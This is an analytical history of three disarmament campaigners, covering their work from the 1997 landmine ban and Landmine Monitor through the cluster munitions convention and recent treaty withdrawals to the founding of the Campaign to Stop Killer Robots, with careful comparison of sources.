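# Jody Williams, Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham: from the landmine ban to the campaign against killer robots

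## Who are Williams, Goose and Wareham, and what did each do in the landmine campaign?

Jody Williams, Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham are disarmament campaigners. In the 1990s they worked together in the coalition that pressed governments to agree the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel landmines. In 2012 and 2013 they helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The same people worked on both campaigns because the landmine coalition stayed together after the treaty. Its member organisations, and a small group of staff who moved between them, went on to campaign against other weapons. In an interview for Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (2019), an academic study of weapons campaigns, Wareham called the fight against mines "the backbone" of all their later work.

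That coalition was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that began in 1992 and had more than a thousand member groups five years later. Landmines are an old and cheap weapon, small explosives that go off when a person steps on or touches them, often long after the war is over. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

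Diplomats have discussed both landmines and killer robots under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The CCW already had a weak protocol on mines when the ICBL began. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, a condensed version of her Nobel lecture, Williams objected that the protocol left commanders to judge in the middle of a battle whether the rules applied.

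Campaigners in this tradition call their work humanitarian disarmament. They seek to prohibit or restrict weapons because of the harm to people, not to preserve a military balance. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen.

### The founding of the ICBL

Before working on landmines, Williams spent eleven years on US policy in Central America, the last six running relief projects for Medical Aid for El Salvador, a Los Angeles charity, according to ICBL's *Ms. Jody Williams*. She had tried and failed to get the groups working on the region's wars to coordinate. In Smith's 2014 podcast interview *Jody Williams*, she recalled being exhausted and considering an ordinary job when two men approached her: Bobby Muller, president of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, and Thomas Gebauer, head of the German relief organisation Medico International. Both organisations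 worked with Cambodian amputees. The men wanted someone to build a political coalition against the mines themselves, and she took "about 37 seconds" to agree.

Muller's foundation hired Williams in late 1991. On 4 December she reached an understanding with an aide to Patrick Leahy, a senator for her home state of Vermont, that Leahy would back the effort in Congress. John English, a Canadian historian and former special ambassador for landmines, describes this in *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2019), an anniversary paper from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). At that stage the international campaign consisted of one American group, one German group and Williams. She admitted to the ICBL (2012) that the name "sounded grandiose", and she did not expect to see a ban in her lifetime.

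Six NGOs then formally founded the campaign in October 1992, when they met in New York and jointly called for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, and for more money for clearance and victims. They were Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and three American groups: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and Muller's veterans' group. Williams became the campaign's coordinator.

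English traces the campaign's goal to the moratorium on American mine exports that Leahy had just got through Congress. Williams has always said it came from the field, from deminers and the people fitting artificial limbs. The texts support her version, since Leahy's law referred to prohibiting exports and "further limiting" use and production, much less than the six groups demanded.

The ICBL had no secretariat or central office. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, describes a coalition whose members met to plan strategy and then did whatever suited their own mandates and countries. Coordinating the campaign meant keeping everyone informed, by fax and telephone until well into 1996, and travelling a great deal to meet campaigners and officials in person.

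Williams was also the coalition's public voice, and she was not diplomatic. At a conference that Canada hosted in Ottawa in October 1996, she berated the French delegate for his government's reluctance. English writes that she did this in close collaboration with some of the Canadian officials. *Her Name Is Jody Williams*, Swanson's review of Williams's memoir, retells how she cursed at an American diplomat who was explaining the merits of "smart" mines that would switch themselves off.

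Goose had been a congressional staffer and a researcher at the Center for Defense Information before he joined Human Rights Watch in 1993, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose*. Human Rights Watch had helped found the ICBL the year before. The Monitor's *Stephen Goose*, a profile from the campaign's research arm, also gives 1993 but names him as a co-founder of the ICBL, which is hard to accept given the dates.

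Goose specialized in strategy and treaty negotiation. Human Rights Watch credits him with a central part in the 1995 CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons. That same year, states reviewing the CCW in Vienna failed to agree on a ban on mines. Goose had therefore seen states in a consensus forum ban a new weapon but not one that armies already had in their stores. He chaired the ICBL from 1997 to 2024.

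Wareham was the most junior of the three. She had taken two degrees in political science in Wellington and worked for a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she then spent 1996 and 1997 at the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, helping Williams coordinate the ICBL. So although the coalition had no secretariat, it did have paid coordinating staff, employed by one of its member groups.

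### Oslo, September 1997

The three worked together at the final negotiations in Oslo, where eighty-nine governments met to turn an Austrian draft into a treaty. The negotiations were part of the Ottawa Process, a series of talks that willing states held outside the CCW, and no single state could veto the text. Campaigners sat in on the negotiations. A photograph in Williams's 1999 essay shows her, Goose and Wareham working on the campaign's responses to the draft, with a caption that begins "Little bureaucracy, no nonsense." Another photograph, which UNODA reprints, was taken just after the treaty's adoption on 18 September. It shows the three and two colleagues giving a T-shirt signed by deminers and mine survivors to Jackie Selebi of South Africa, who chaired the talks.

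Responding to the draft was urgent because the United States wanted exceptions. Its military pointed to the Korean peninsula, and its negotiators asked to keep using antipersonnel mines around anti-tank mines. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister who had started the process, was looking for a way to bring the Americans in, and some campaigners booed him as he entered the hall. The campaign demanded "no loopholes, no exceptions, and no reservations", and Williams made it politically risky for Canada to compromise. Swanson quotes her warning a Canadian official, "If Canada caves, we will publicly fry your foreign minister."

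The Americans did not get their exception and withdrew. The treaty still fell short of the campaign's slogan. It lets states keep some mines for training, and it allows anti-vehicle mines with devices that explode when somebody tries to move them. Williams listed both as concerns in her Nobel lecture, along with limited language on victims and the lack of any direct obligation on non-state armed groups. English adds mines that a soldier fires by remote control, such as the claymore. Even so, Williams said the negotiators had ended with a stronger text than they started with, which she thought might never have happened before.

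Their job titles suggest that at Oslo Williams spoke for the coalition and confronted governments, Goose worked on strategy and text from his position at Human Rights Watch, and Wareham supported the coordination. In practice their roles overlapped. The photograph shows all three working on the draft, and the ICBL describes Williams as "a chief strategist" as well as a spokesperson.

The record of who wrote which response or persuaded which delegation is thin, and most of it comes from the participants. Williams wrote the essay and the memoir. Goose's and Wareham's careers are known chiefly from biographies published by their employer and the campaign, and Human Rights Watch credits Goose with an "instrumental role" in the treaty without naming a clause or a meeting. English's history supports Williams's part, but he was not fully independent, since he had worked for the Canadian government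 on the same cause. His narrative mentions Goose only as Williams's co-author and does not mention Wareham. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen had no stake in the campaign, but for Wareham's role they too relied on an interview with her and on her employer's biography.

Goose and Williams met through the landmine work and later married. By 1998 they were also writing the campaign's history together. In a passage English quotes, they recalled that many campaigners at first feared governments would "hijack" the issue, but that trust then grew quickly between the ICBL's leaders and a core group led by Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa. English's account of the diplomacy broadly supports this, though he also shows how much suspicion of Canada remained in Oslo.

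### The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize

On 10 October 1997, three weeks after the Oslo talks ended, the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1997) announced that the Peace Prize would go "in two equal parts" to the ICBL and to its coordinator, Jody Williams. Goose and Wareham both worked for the ICBL but are not laureates. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ICBL and Jody Williams Receive Nobel Peace Prize* (1997) reported that Rae McGrath, founder of the Mines Advisory Group, accepted the ICBL's share at the December ceremony.

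Some profiles misstate who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian publication Ny Tid, introducing Wareham's *The killing robots must be stopped before it's too late!*, called her a former Peace Prize winner who had received the 1997 award with Williams. Human Rights Watch, Wareham's own employer, names the ICBL and Williams as the co-laureates. The error may come from member groups speaking more loosely about the award. Physicians for Human Rights, for example, says in *Our Work Isn’t Finished Yet* that it shared in the prize as a founding member of the campaign. An organisation can reasonably say that, but it does not make individual staff laureates.

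Williams has never been at ease with receiving half of the Nobel Peace Prize personally. She told the ICBL in 2012 that the others in the campaign were "as important to winning the Peace Prize". But she did use the prize to publicize the campaign. *My Name Is Jody Williams* (Williams, 2013) describes the day of the announcement, when television trucks filled the field in front of her house in Vermont and reporters from several countries asked how the campaign would now press the Clinton administration and the other holdouts. She answered their questions until eight in the evening.

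She also believes that the prize brought more governments to Ottawa in December, where 122 signed a treaty that some 89 had negotiated in Oslo. It may have helped, but 154 states had attended a preparatory conference in Brussels in June, well before the prize, so there were already far more potential signatories than states that took part in the Oslo negotiations.

### Landmine Monitor and the years to 2008

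The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. That year the ICBL published the first Landmine Monitor, an annual report in which non-governmental researchers track how states comply. The Monitor describes itself as the first sustained and coordinated effort by NGOs around the world to check compliance with a disarmament or humanitarian law treaty. The ICBL started this work without being appointed by governments.

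All three worked on the Monitor, and the credits for it overlap. The Monitor calls Goose its "intellectual architect", and Human Rights Watch says that he created it. In the author notes to *Banning Landmines*, which the three edited together in 2008, he is described only as having "helped create" it, at least in the version carried by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Wareham joined Human Rights Watch in 1998 and became the Monitor's global coordinator, and the organisation credits her with "establishing and coordinating" the project. Williams stepped down as the campaign's coordinator in February 1998 to become a roving ambassador for it, and from 1999 to 2004 she was senior editor of the Monitor's report, which ran to a thousand pages a year. Most likely, Goose designed the system and Wareham built and ran it, but all these descriptions come from people or organisations that helped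 produce the Monitor.

Goose also led the ICBL's delegation to every meeting of the treaty's members from 1998. At the Bangkok meeting in September 2003, he spoke to governments for the whole coalition, as Williams had done before the treaty. *Landmine Eradication* (Goose, 2004) is an excerpt from that speech.

Wareham left Human Rights Watch in 2006 to become advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand, where she stayed until 2008. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put her work on the Monitor after Oxfam. That must be a mistake, since UNODA and Human Rights Watch both give the earlier dates and she told them herself that she had started at Human Rights Watch in 1998. By then Williams had turned much of her attention elsewhere. In January 2006 she and five other women who had won the Peace Prize launched the Nobel Women's Initiative, which supports women's organisations working for peace and equality.

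Wareham and Goose both worked on the 2008 convention that banned cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. There is better evidence from outside the trio on this campaign, and it does not show Goose or Human Rights Watch leading the call for a ban. Human Rights Watch at first opposed a ban and asked for a moratorium, saying that new rules were hard to argue for while many states using the weapon were not properly applying the old ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, drawing on John Borrie, who was then in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, report that three other campaigners, Richard Moyes, Thomas Nash and Rae McGrath, did most to shape the strategy in 2004 and 2005. Goose was among the people the three had to persuade to seek a complete ban, the same demand made for landmines.

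## What campaigning method did they draw from the landmine ban?

The demand for a complete ban was part of a method that Williams, Goose and Wareham used first against landmines and then against other weapons. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the 1997 prize, it suggested that the landmine campaign could be "a model for similar processes in the future". In her 1999 essay for the Nobel Foundation, Williams tried to explain why the campaign had worked.

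The first reason she gave was the end of the Cold War, which no campaigner could reproduce. Washington and Moscow no longer dominated diplomacy, so other governments had more room to act on their own. People could also look beyond nuclear war to the weapons that had actually hurt civilians. Her other reasons concern choices the campaign made.

### How the coalition worked

The campaign's authority came from fieldwork. Relief agencies, medical charities, and refugee and children's organisations had to rearrange their programmes around mined land, and Williams wrote that this made them the experts. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe how the campaign used that knowledge to publish yearly figures for victims and amputees, estimates of lost farmland and of the burden on health services, and pictures of the suffering.

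The same experience convinced these organisations that they could not solve the problem while armies kept the weapon, so they asked for a total ban. Few others thought that realistic. The International Committee of the Red Cross had singled out mines as a grave humanitarian problem as early as the 1950s, but its leaders preferred a rule that mines must destroy themselves after a time. It did not endorse a ban until February 1994, sixteen months after the ICBL was founded.

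Williams saw the landmine campaign's lack of a central office as a strength, though she thought outsiders misunderstood it. A headquarters, she believed, would have let member groups leave the work to others. Without one, each group had to find its own way to contribute, so each could feel that the campaign was its own. When members met, they agreed on steps they believed they could achieve, which kept up a sense of progress.

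Such a loose coalition depended on constant communication. Campaigners who knew what was happening in other countries could speak with authority to officials at home. Williams says the ICBL often heard of developments before governments did, and that officials came to rely on it for information. She attributes the close cooperation with governments to meeting in person, and rejects the popular story that the campaign owed its success to email. Campaigners used email relatively little with people outside the coalition.

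Williams did not rank these elements, and an account of one success by its own coordinator cannot show which of them mattered most. By comparison, several of the same organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded a network to campaign on small arms in October 1998, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that they disagreed about whether the problem was one of human rights, development or conflict prevention. Human Rights Watch was also wary of seeking a ban on transfers because of the American gun lobby. These groups had the contacts and the expertise but no single demand, and the treaty that followed in 2013 regulates the arms trade without banning any weapon.

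### The Ottawa Process

The ICBL could not negotiate a treaty itself. In the spring of 1996, while states were reviewing the CCW in Geneva, it called on governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and form a bloc. Williams remembered the first meetings as "very tentative". The third took place on 3 May, as the review conference ended with only modest new limits on mines. Canada then offered to host a meeting in October where the pro-ban states could plan their next steps.

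Fifty states took part in that meeting and another 24 observed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an anniversary article. The participants signed a declaration of intent. At the end, Axworthy invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Williams writes that even the states that truly wanted a ban were "horrified". But they had just said publicly that they wanted one, and she argues that they had to respond. Besides showing strength in numbers, the bloc had led governments to commit themselves before anyone asked them to do something difficult.

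The bloc then negotiated the treaty at Oslo. Williams believed that a consensus rule there would inevitably have produced "a gutted treaty". The American requests for exceptions support her view, because under the CCW's consensus rule the United States could have blocked the text until it got them. Governments signed the treaty in December 1997, on Axworthy's schedule. Williams credited governments and campaigners equally. She wrote that governments would never have taken the step without public pressure, and that the treaty would have remained "a utopian dream" without willing governments.

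One drawback of leaving the consensus forum was that states that disliked the treaty could stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined, according to *Nobel laureates urge Baltics, Poland and Finland to reconsider landmine treaty withdrawal* (2025), from the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT. Campaigners hoped that the stigma attached to mines would restrain those states anyway, and for a long time it seems to have restrained the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the country produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

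### *Banning Landmines* and the use of monitoring

In *Banning landmines*, Williams, Goose and Wareham (2008) reviewed the treaty's first decade and considered what else the method could achieve. The first half covers how states had carried out the treaty and efforts to bring in more governments and armed groups. The second half covers the landmine movement's influence on other causes, including cluster munitions and disability rights. The three editors' jointly written introduction is titled "Banning Landmines and Beyond". The book is largely by insiders, including activists, mine survivors and diplomats who had negotiated the treaty. *Rebecca Root on Banning Landmines* (Root, 2009) is a review of the book in *Human Rights & Human Welfare*, a University of Denver journal.

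Williams and Goose wrote the chapter on the method, "Citizen Diplomacy and the Ottawa Process: A Lasting Model?" Williams's 1999 essay also had a question mark in its title, but in it she was confident that the partnership between campaigners and governments could work again. By 2008 a second attempt, this time against cluster munitions, was under way, and Goose covered it in "Cluster Munitions in the Crosshairs: In Pursuit of a Prohibition". Williams also wrote the closing chapter, on human security, the idea that governments should protect people and not only the state. This idea justifies the method because, if security means the safety of people, a weapon's usefulness to an army does not settle whether the army should keep it.

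Wareham wrote "Evidence-Based Advocacy", the chapter on monitoring by civil society. In 1999 Williams had mentioned compliance only briefly, as part of the campaign's work after the treaty. With Landmine Monitor, monitoring compliance became a campaigning tool of its own. Campaigners, who had earlier gathered facts about mines, began to gather facts about governments and use them to press those governments at treaty meetings.

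A recent example is Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026). In June, the organisation told member states that public sources, including Ukrainian military units' own social media, suggested that people in Ukraine were making antipersonnel mines and that the country's armed forces were using them. It asked the other members to press Ukraine to investigate and to stop. It also raised the case of Greece, which should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 but was still sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2025.

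Human Rights Watch counts only a few known or alleged breaches since 1999, which suggests that most members have taken their obligations seriously. It is harder to say how much of that is due to the monitoring. Goose's other chapter in the book, "Goodwill Yields Good Results", is about cooperative compliance, in which members help and persuade one another to keep their promises. Still, Greece missed its deadline by many years, and campaigners could not force it to act.

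### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions were an obvious place to try the method again. Wareham described them to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen as a different weapon "with similar problems to landmines". The Cluster Munition Coalition formed in 2003, and its steering group was the ICBL's steering committee plus PAX.

The new coalition had the old one's members, but it did not at first demand a total ban as the old one had, and Goose was among those who needed persuading to support one. In November 2006, Human Rights Watch (2006) still said that it and the coalition were calling for a prohibition on "unreliable and inaccurate" cluster munitions. Such a prohibition would have let armies keep any model they could defend as reliable.

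Campaigners were clearer about the choice of forum. States were then holding another review conference of the CCW, and their five years of CCW talks on anti-vehicle mines had produced no result. Human Rights Watch predicted that talks on cluster munitions would end up in the same "quagmire".

In 2007 Norway began talks outside the CCW, as Canada had done for landmines. Goose, writing for the website openDemocracy, expected them to produce a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", wording that left room for exceptions. But when negotiators agreed on a text in Dublin in May 2008, Goose told them on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008) that it was "a comprehensive ban on cluster munitions as a class of weapons". This was nearly true, though the definition leaves out a few weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, each designed to find a single target,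 and that meet other technical conditions.

The convention bans use, production and transfer, and gives states eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and took effect on 1 August 2010.

Members of the CCW were also discussing cluster munitions in 2008, but their talks ended that November with no agreement. Goose responded in the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement to the Final Plenary of the Convention on Conventional Weapons* (2008) that the coalition was "not surprised". Such a close comparison between two diplomatic forums is rare, and it supports leaving the one that requires consensus. As with the landmine ban, though, the United States, Russia and China stayed outside the treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

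The success is weaker evidence of whether the method would work on a weapon unlike a landmine. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that professional campaigners reuse the method because they have spent years acquiring particular skills and contacts, and when one campaign ends they look for another problem to use them on, whether or not the political moment is right. That may well describe what happened in 2003, but the approach the campaigners already knew also suited the problem of cluster munitions.

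### The withdrawals since 2025

Goose was confident that the new rules would last, saying in Human Rights Watch's *International* (2010) that the stigma against cluster munitions was so strong that "no nation should ever use them again". In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention, which still had 124 members in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

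The Mine Ban Treaty then lost five members in two months, more than any humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost before. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to a statement by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) regretting the withdrawals.

All five governments gave Russia as the reason. On 18 March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal in a joint statement, citing the growing threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" over weapons (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Ukraine, which was already fighting, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according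 to Global Rift. The treaty does not allow suspension, or withdrawal during a war.

Ukraine's complaint points to a weakness in the method. By leaving the CCW, the campaign got a strong treaty that Russia never had to accept. Russia's neighbours accepted this while they felt safe, but after 2022 they saw themselves as bound by a rule that their most likely enemy ignored.

Williams responded as she had in the 1990s, by gathering prominent people behind a single demand. She and the ICBL prepared a statement urging the five to stay, and a hundred Nobel laureates signed it, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa. In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025), she said, "Landmines do not stop an invasion or influence the outcome of a war." Many soldiers would dispute this. Russian minefields, which included antipersonnel mines, did much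 to slow Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. Her other point, that mines kill and injure far more civilians than soldiers, is much better supported.

Wareham and Lodenius (2025), in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, pointed out that Finland and Poland had waited until 2012 to join the treaty so that their armies could first make sure they had alternatives. Since then the Finnish company Insta had developed a charge that goes off only when an operator presses a button, and says the treaty allows it. Wareham and Lodenius could not see why either country needed mines that a passer-by sets off when such alternatives were available. They suspected that the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do anything to defend themselves.

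This argument is stronger than Williams's because it starts from the premise that the threat from Russia is real and concerns only whether mines are a sensible response. It is not a full answer to a defence minister who wants every option available.

In Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Wareham called Ukrainian President Zelensky's first proposal, to leave the treaty altogether, "effectively a symbolic move to gain political cover".

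The public replies came mainly from Williams and Wareham. But Goose, again speaking for the Cluster Munition Coalition, had warned governments at the Oslo signing that a convention must be "nurtured and tended to constantly" (2008).

Wareham and Lodenius had asked governments to express "more than regret". When the treaty's members met in December 2025, they expressed "regret" in their final report, though they rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that the text was too weak. Abramson reports that in the same week the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use of mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland were planning to produce mines.

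No other member had followed the five in withdrawing from the treaty by November 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined, leaving 162 states bound by it, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 casualties for 2025, the most in five years, but the increase came mainly from Myanmar and Syria and was unrelated to the withdrawals.

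Williams still holds her earlier view of what security means. In April 2026 she asked an online question to a conference in Kyiv about how to rebuild an international system that attends to "human security, not just national security", according to Kyiv Security Forum's *It is necessary to restore an international system centered on human security* (2026).

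## How did they help to start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and who did what?

Unlike the landmine campaign, which grew out of the work of deminers and relief agencies, the campaign against killer robots started with academics, several years before Williams, Goose and Wareham took up the subject. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of campaigning, began calling on states to negotiate a "global code of conduct" on autonomous weapons. Two years later he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow.

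The academics wanted the large disarmament organisations to back them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen recount that Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross both declined at first, dismissing the issue as "too science-fiction". Wareham does not dispute that the academics were first, and in her foreword to Hunt's *Campaigners Kit* (2020), a handbook for activists, she credits roboticists and artificial intelligence experts with raising the alarm.

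A few people from the earlier campaigns were interested in autonomous weapons before their organisations were. Richard Moyes, who had pushed for a complete ban on cluster munitions, said in March 2008 that he would like to campaign against autonomous weapons next, but he found little support where he worked. In April 2011 Williams published an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". This was six months before Human Rights Watch had the subject even on an internal list. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the statement that launched the coalition, mentions Williams's article twice.

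### From a memo to a coalition

That list was a planning memo from October 2011. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that colleagues passed it around "for about a year with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012, Article 36, a small British group that Moyes and Thomas Nash had set up the year before, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch then began work on a report. Wareham moved from New Zealand to the United States that year. She told Collective 20, a writers' group, that she moved because it made little sense to keep travelling halfway around the world.

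Seven organisations met in New York in autumn 2012 and agreed to form a coalition. According to the campaign's launch statement, they met on 19 October and all seven were members of the steering committee. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give the date as 17 November, and their list of the seven includes three groups that were not on the committee at the launch: Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a Latin American network. The campaign's date is more likely to be right, because its organisers wrote the statement six months after the meeting, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen wrote seven years later, partly from interviews. They may have mistaken two meetings for one.

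Wareham recalls that the people around the table agreed on the goal of a ban, made themselves the steering committee, and then invited other groups to endorse what they had decided. Her division had first approached "like-minded NGOs" from the cluster munitions campaign, and only later Sharkey.

On 19 November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked for both, wrote it. Goose edited it and Williams commented extensively on it, according to Wareham. The report sorts weapons by how much a person is involved: a human "in the loop" orders each attack, a human "on the loop" can override a machine that attacks by itself, and a human "out of the loop" does not intervene. The report called for a treaty and national laws to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone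 built them.

The public launch followed in London. On 22 April 2013 the steering committee, by then nine organisations, spent the day planning with 60 people from 33 NGOs. The next day a human-shaped "friendly" robot crossed Parliament Square handing out bumper stickers.

### Why the campaign began when it did

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, attributes the campaign to endorsement by powerful organisations. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent depends most on whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross are involved. She adds in *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, that nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee within a month of the report.

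This account does not fit easily with the October meeting, where seven of the nine agreed to form a coalition before Human Rights Watch had published its report. But Human Rights Watch took part in that meeting, and the others presumably knew what it was preparing, so its private support could have been decisive before publication.

Carpenter also thinks that a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross committee, made autonomous weapons a respectable concern. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found little urgency in the speech. Kellenberger said that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons, and he asked the audience to consider that they might cause fewer civilian casualties.

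Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen offer a different explanation, in which organisations and their professional staff compete to control new issues. Whoever moves early can decide how a campaign defines the problem and who leads it. On their reading, Human Rights Watch acted after Article 36 had spoken because it did not want to lose that influence. In their view, it wanted a ban because its staff knew how to campaign for one. Regulation would have drawn them into technical debates about degrees of autonomy, in which the ICRAC academics were the experts.

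Parts of this fit badly with the evidence. Human Rights Watch had its memo five months before Article 36 went public, and if the memo then circulated for a year without urgency, the announcement in March cannot have caused much alarm. It is also unclear whether the academics and the campaigners wanted different things. Carpenter writes that at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, ICRAC proposed a norm against deploying autonomous weapons, and by the campaign's launch it supported a ban.

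Wareham's own explanation is more mundane. She told Collective 20 that autonomous weapons had been on the Arms Division's list of concerns for years, but "we didn't have the resources or the time". By 2011 her colleagues were watching developments "with growing horror". The timing is plausible, because the cluster munitions convention had taken effect in August 2010. Her account differs from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's mainly on motive, and it agrees with another of their findings, that new campaigns start when an old one frees up its staff.

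The dates can show who spoke first, but not whether one organisation acted because another had. The evidence for what people inside Human Rights Watch were thinking is what Wareham remembered in interviews in 2017 and 2020, and she had an obvious interest in how the story sounded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen quote neither Goose nor Williams on the question. Organisations that cooperate can quite possibly be rivals too, but nobody has documented rivalry here. It is much clearer that the academics had been asking for action for five years and got a campaign only when experienced staff became free to run one.

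### The division of work

The launch statement listed the topics each spokesperson could discuss with journalists, which suggests their intended roles. Williams would explain why so many groups were coming together. Goose would argue that a ban was necessary and achievable, and discuss American policy. Wareham would describe the campaign and its plans. The three had worked in a similar way in Oslo in 1997, but Wareham now had Williams's old job as coordinator.

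Goose directed the Arms Division at Human Rights Watch, where Wareham was advocacy director. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen mistakenly give her his title. Human Rights Watch was also the coalition's "initial coordinator", so Goose was in charge of the office that ran it.

Wareham built the coalition's membership. The coalition had 51 NGOs in about two dozen countries in May 2014, and by 2020 she counted 165 groups in 65 countries, though she acknowledged that some were single activists, including one in Moscow. She also represented the coalition at meetings of officials and soldiers, and in 2018 she sat on a panel about AI and modern conflict at the Munich Security Conference (Wareham 2018).

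In August 2020 Wareham published *Stopping Killer Robots*, a survey of what governments had said about autonomous weapons. With Landmine Monitor she had tracked whether states kept their promises, but there was no treaty on autonomous weapons, so she recorded their positions instead. Some of these needed interpreting. China said it supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them, and Wareham told Collective 20 that it could be listed as a supporter only "with an asterisk". In her reading, the US Defense Department's November 2012 policy "curbs use but it green-lights development".

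Williams brought in the Nobel Women's Initiative, which joined the steering committee, and then other Peace Prize laureates. On 12 May 2014, the day before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, 20 laureates endorsed a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) reports that they were 14 people and six organisations. The laureates asked whether humanity could afford a new arms race, and warned that machines might make it easier to go to war. Williams herself delivered the statement to the diplomats in Geneva.

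The signatories included Desmond Tutu, F.W. de Klerk and Lech Wałęsa, but many of the others were already close to the campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) lists seven women from the Nobel Women's Initiative, including Williams, and they made up half of the individual signatories. The organisations that signed included Pugwash, a co-founder of the campaign, and the ICBL, which Goose chaired. The statement was useful publicity but weaker evidence of outside support.

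Williams also used the Geneva meeting to complain that none of the 18 experts the organisers had invited to speak was a woman. Officials privately told men in the campaign that there were "no suitable women". She wrote about this in *Foreign Policy* that June. Article 36 began a list of men who promised not to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days.

She kept speaking for the campaign for years. In Reuters' *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban killer robots* (2019), she tells the German government, "You cannot lead from the rear," and she and other activists warn that armies could deploy fully autonomous weapons within three or four years.

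Sparrow published an article called "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007, two years before he helped to found ICRAC. Williams did not coin the term, although Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that she had. Williams may well have persuaded the campaigners to adopt it, which would explain why Wareham remembered her coining it.

### Their arguments against autonomous weapons

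Williams and Goose presented *Losing Humanity* in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots* (2012), and Truthout's *Killer Robots* has the transcript. Williams made the moral argument and Goose the legal one, which was much how they divided the work.

Williams objects to any machine deciding to kill, which she says in the launch statement "crosses a fundamental moral line". She told the interviewer that a soldier may hold fire out of compassion, but that a robot is very unlikely to. She also feared that a country would go to war more easily if its soldiers did not have to face death, and that people would end up serving technology.

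On the programme, Williams was asked about a point by Tom Standage of *The Economist*, that engineers could program robot soldiers not to rape or burn down villages, and that robots would not act out of anger. She replied that machines could not make such judgements and lacked empathy. This answers only part of the objection. Robots without feelings would show no mercy, but they would not take revenge either, and nobody in 2012 had the evidence to settle which matters more in practice.

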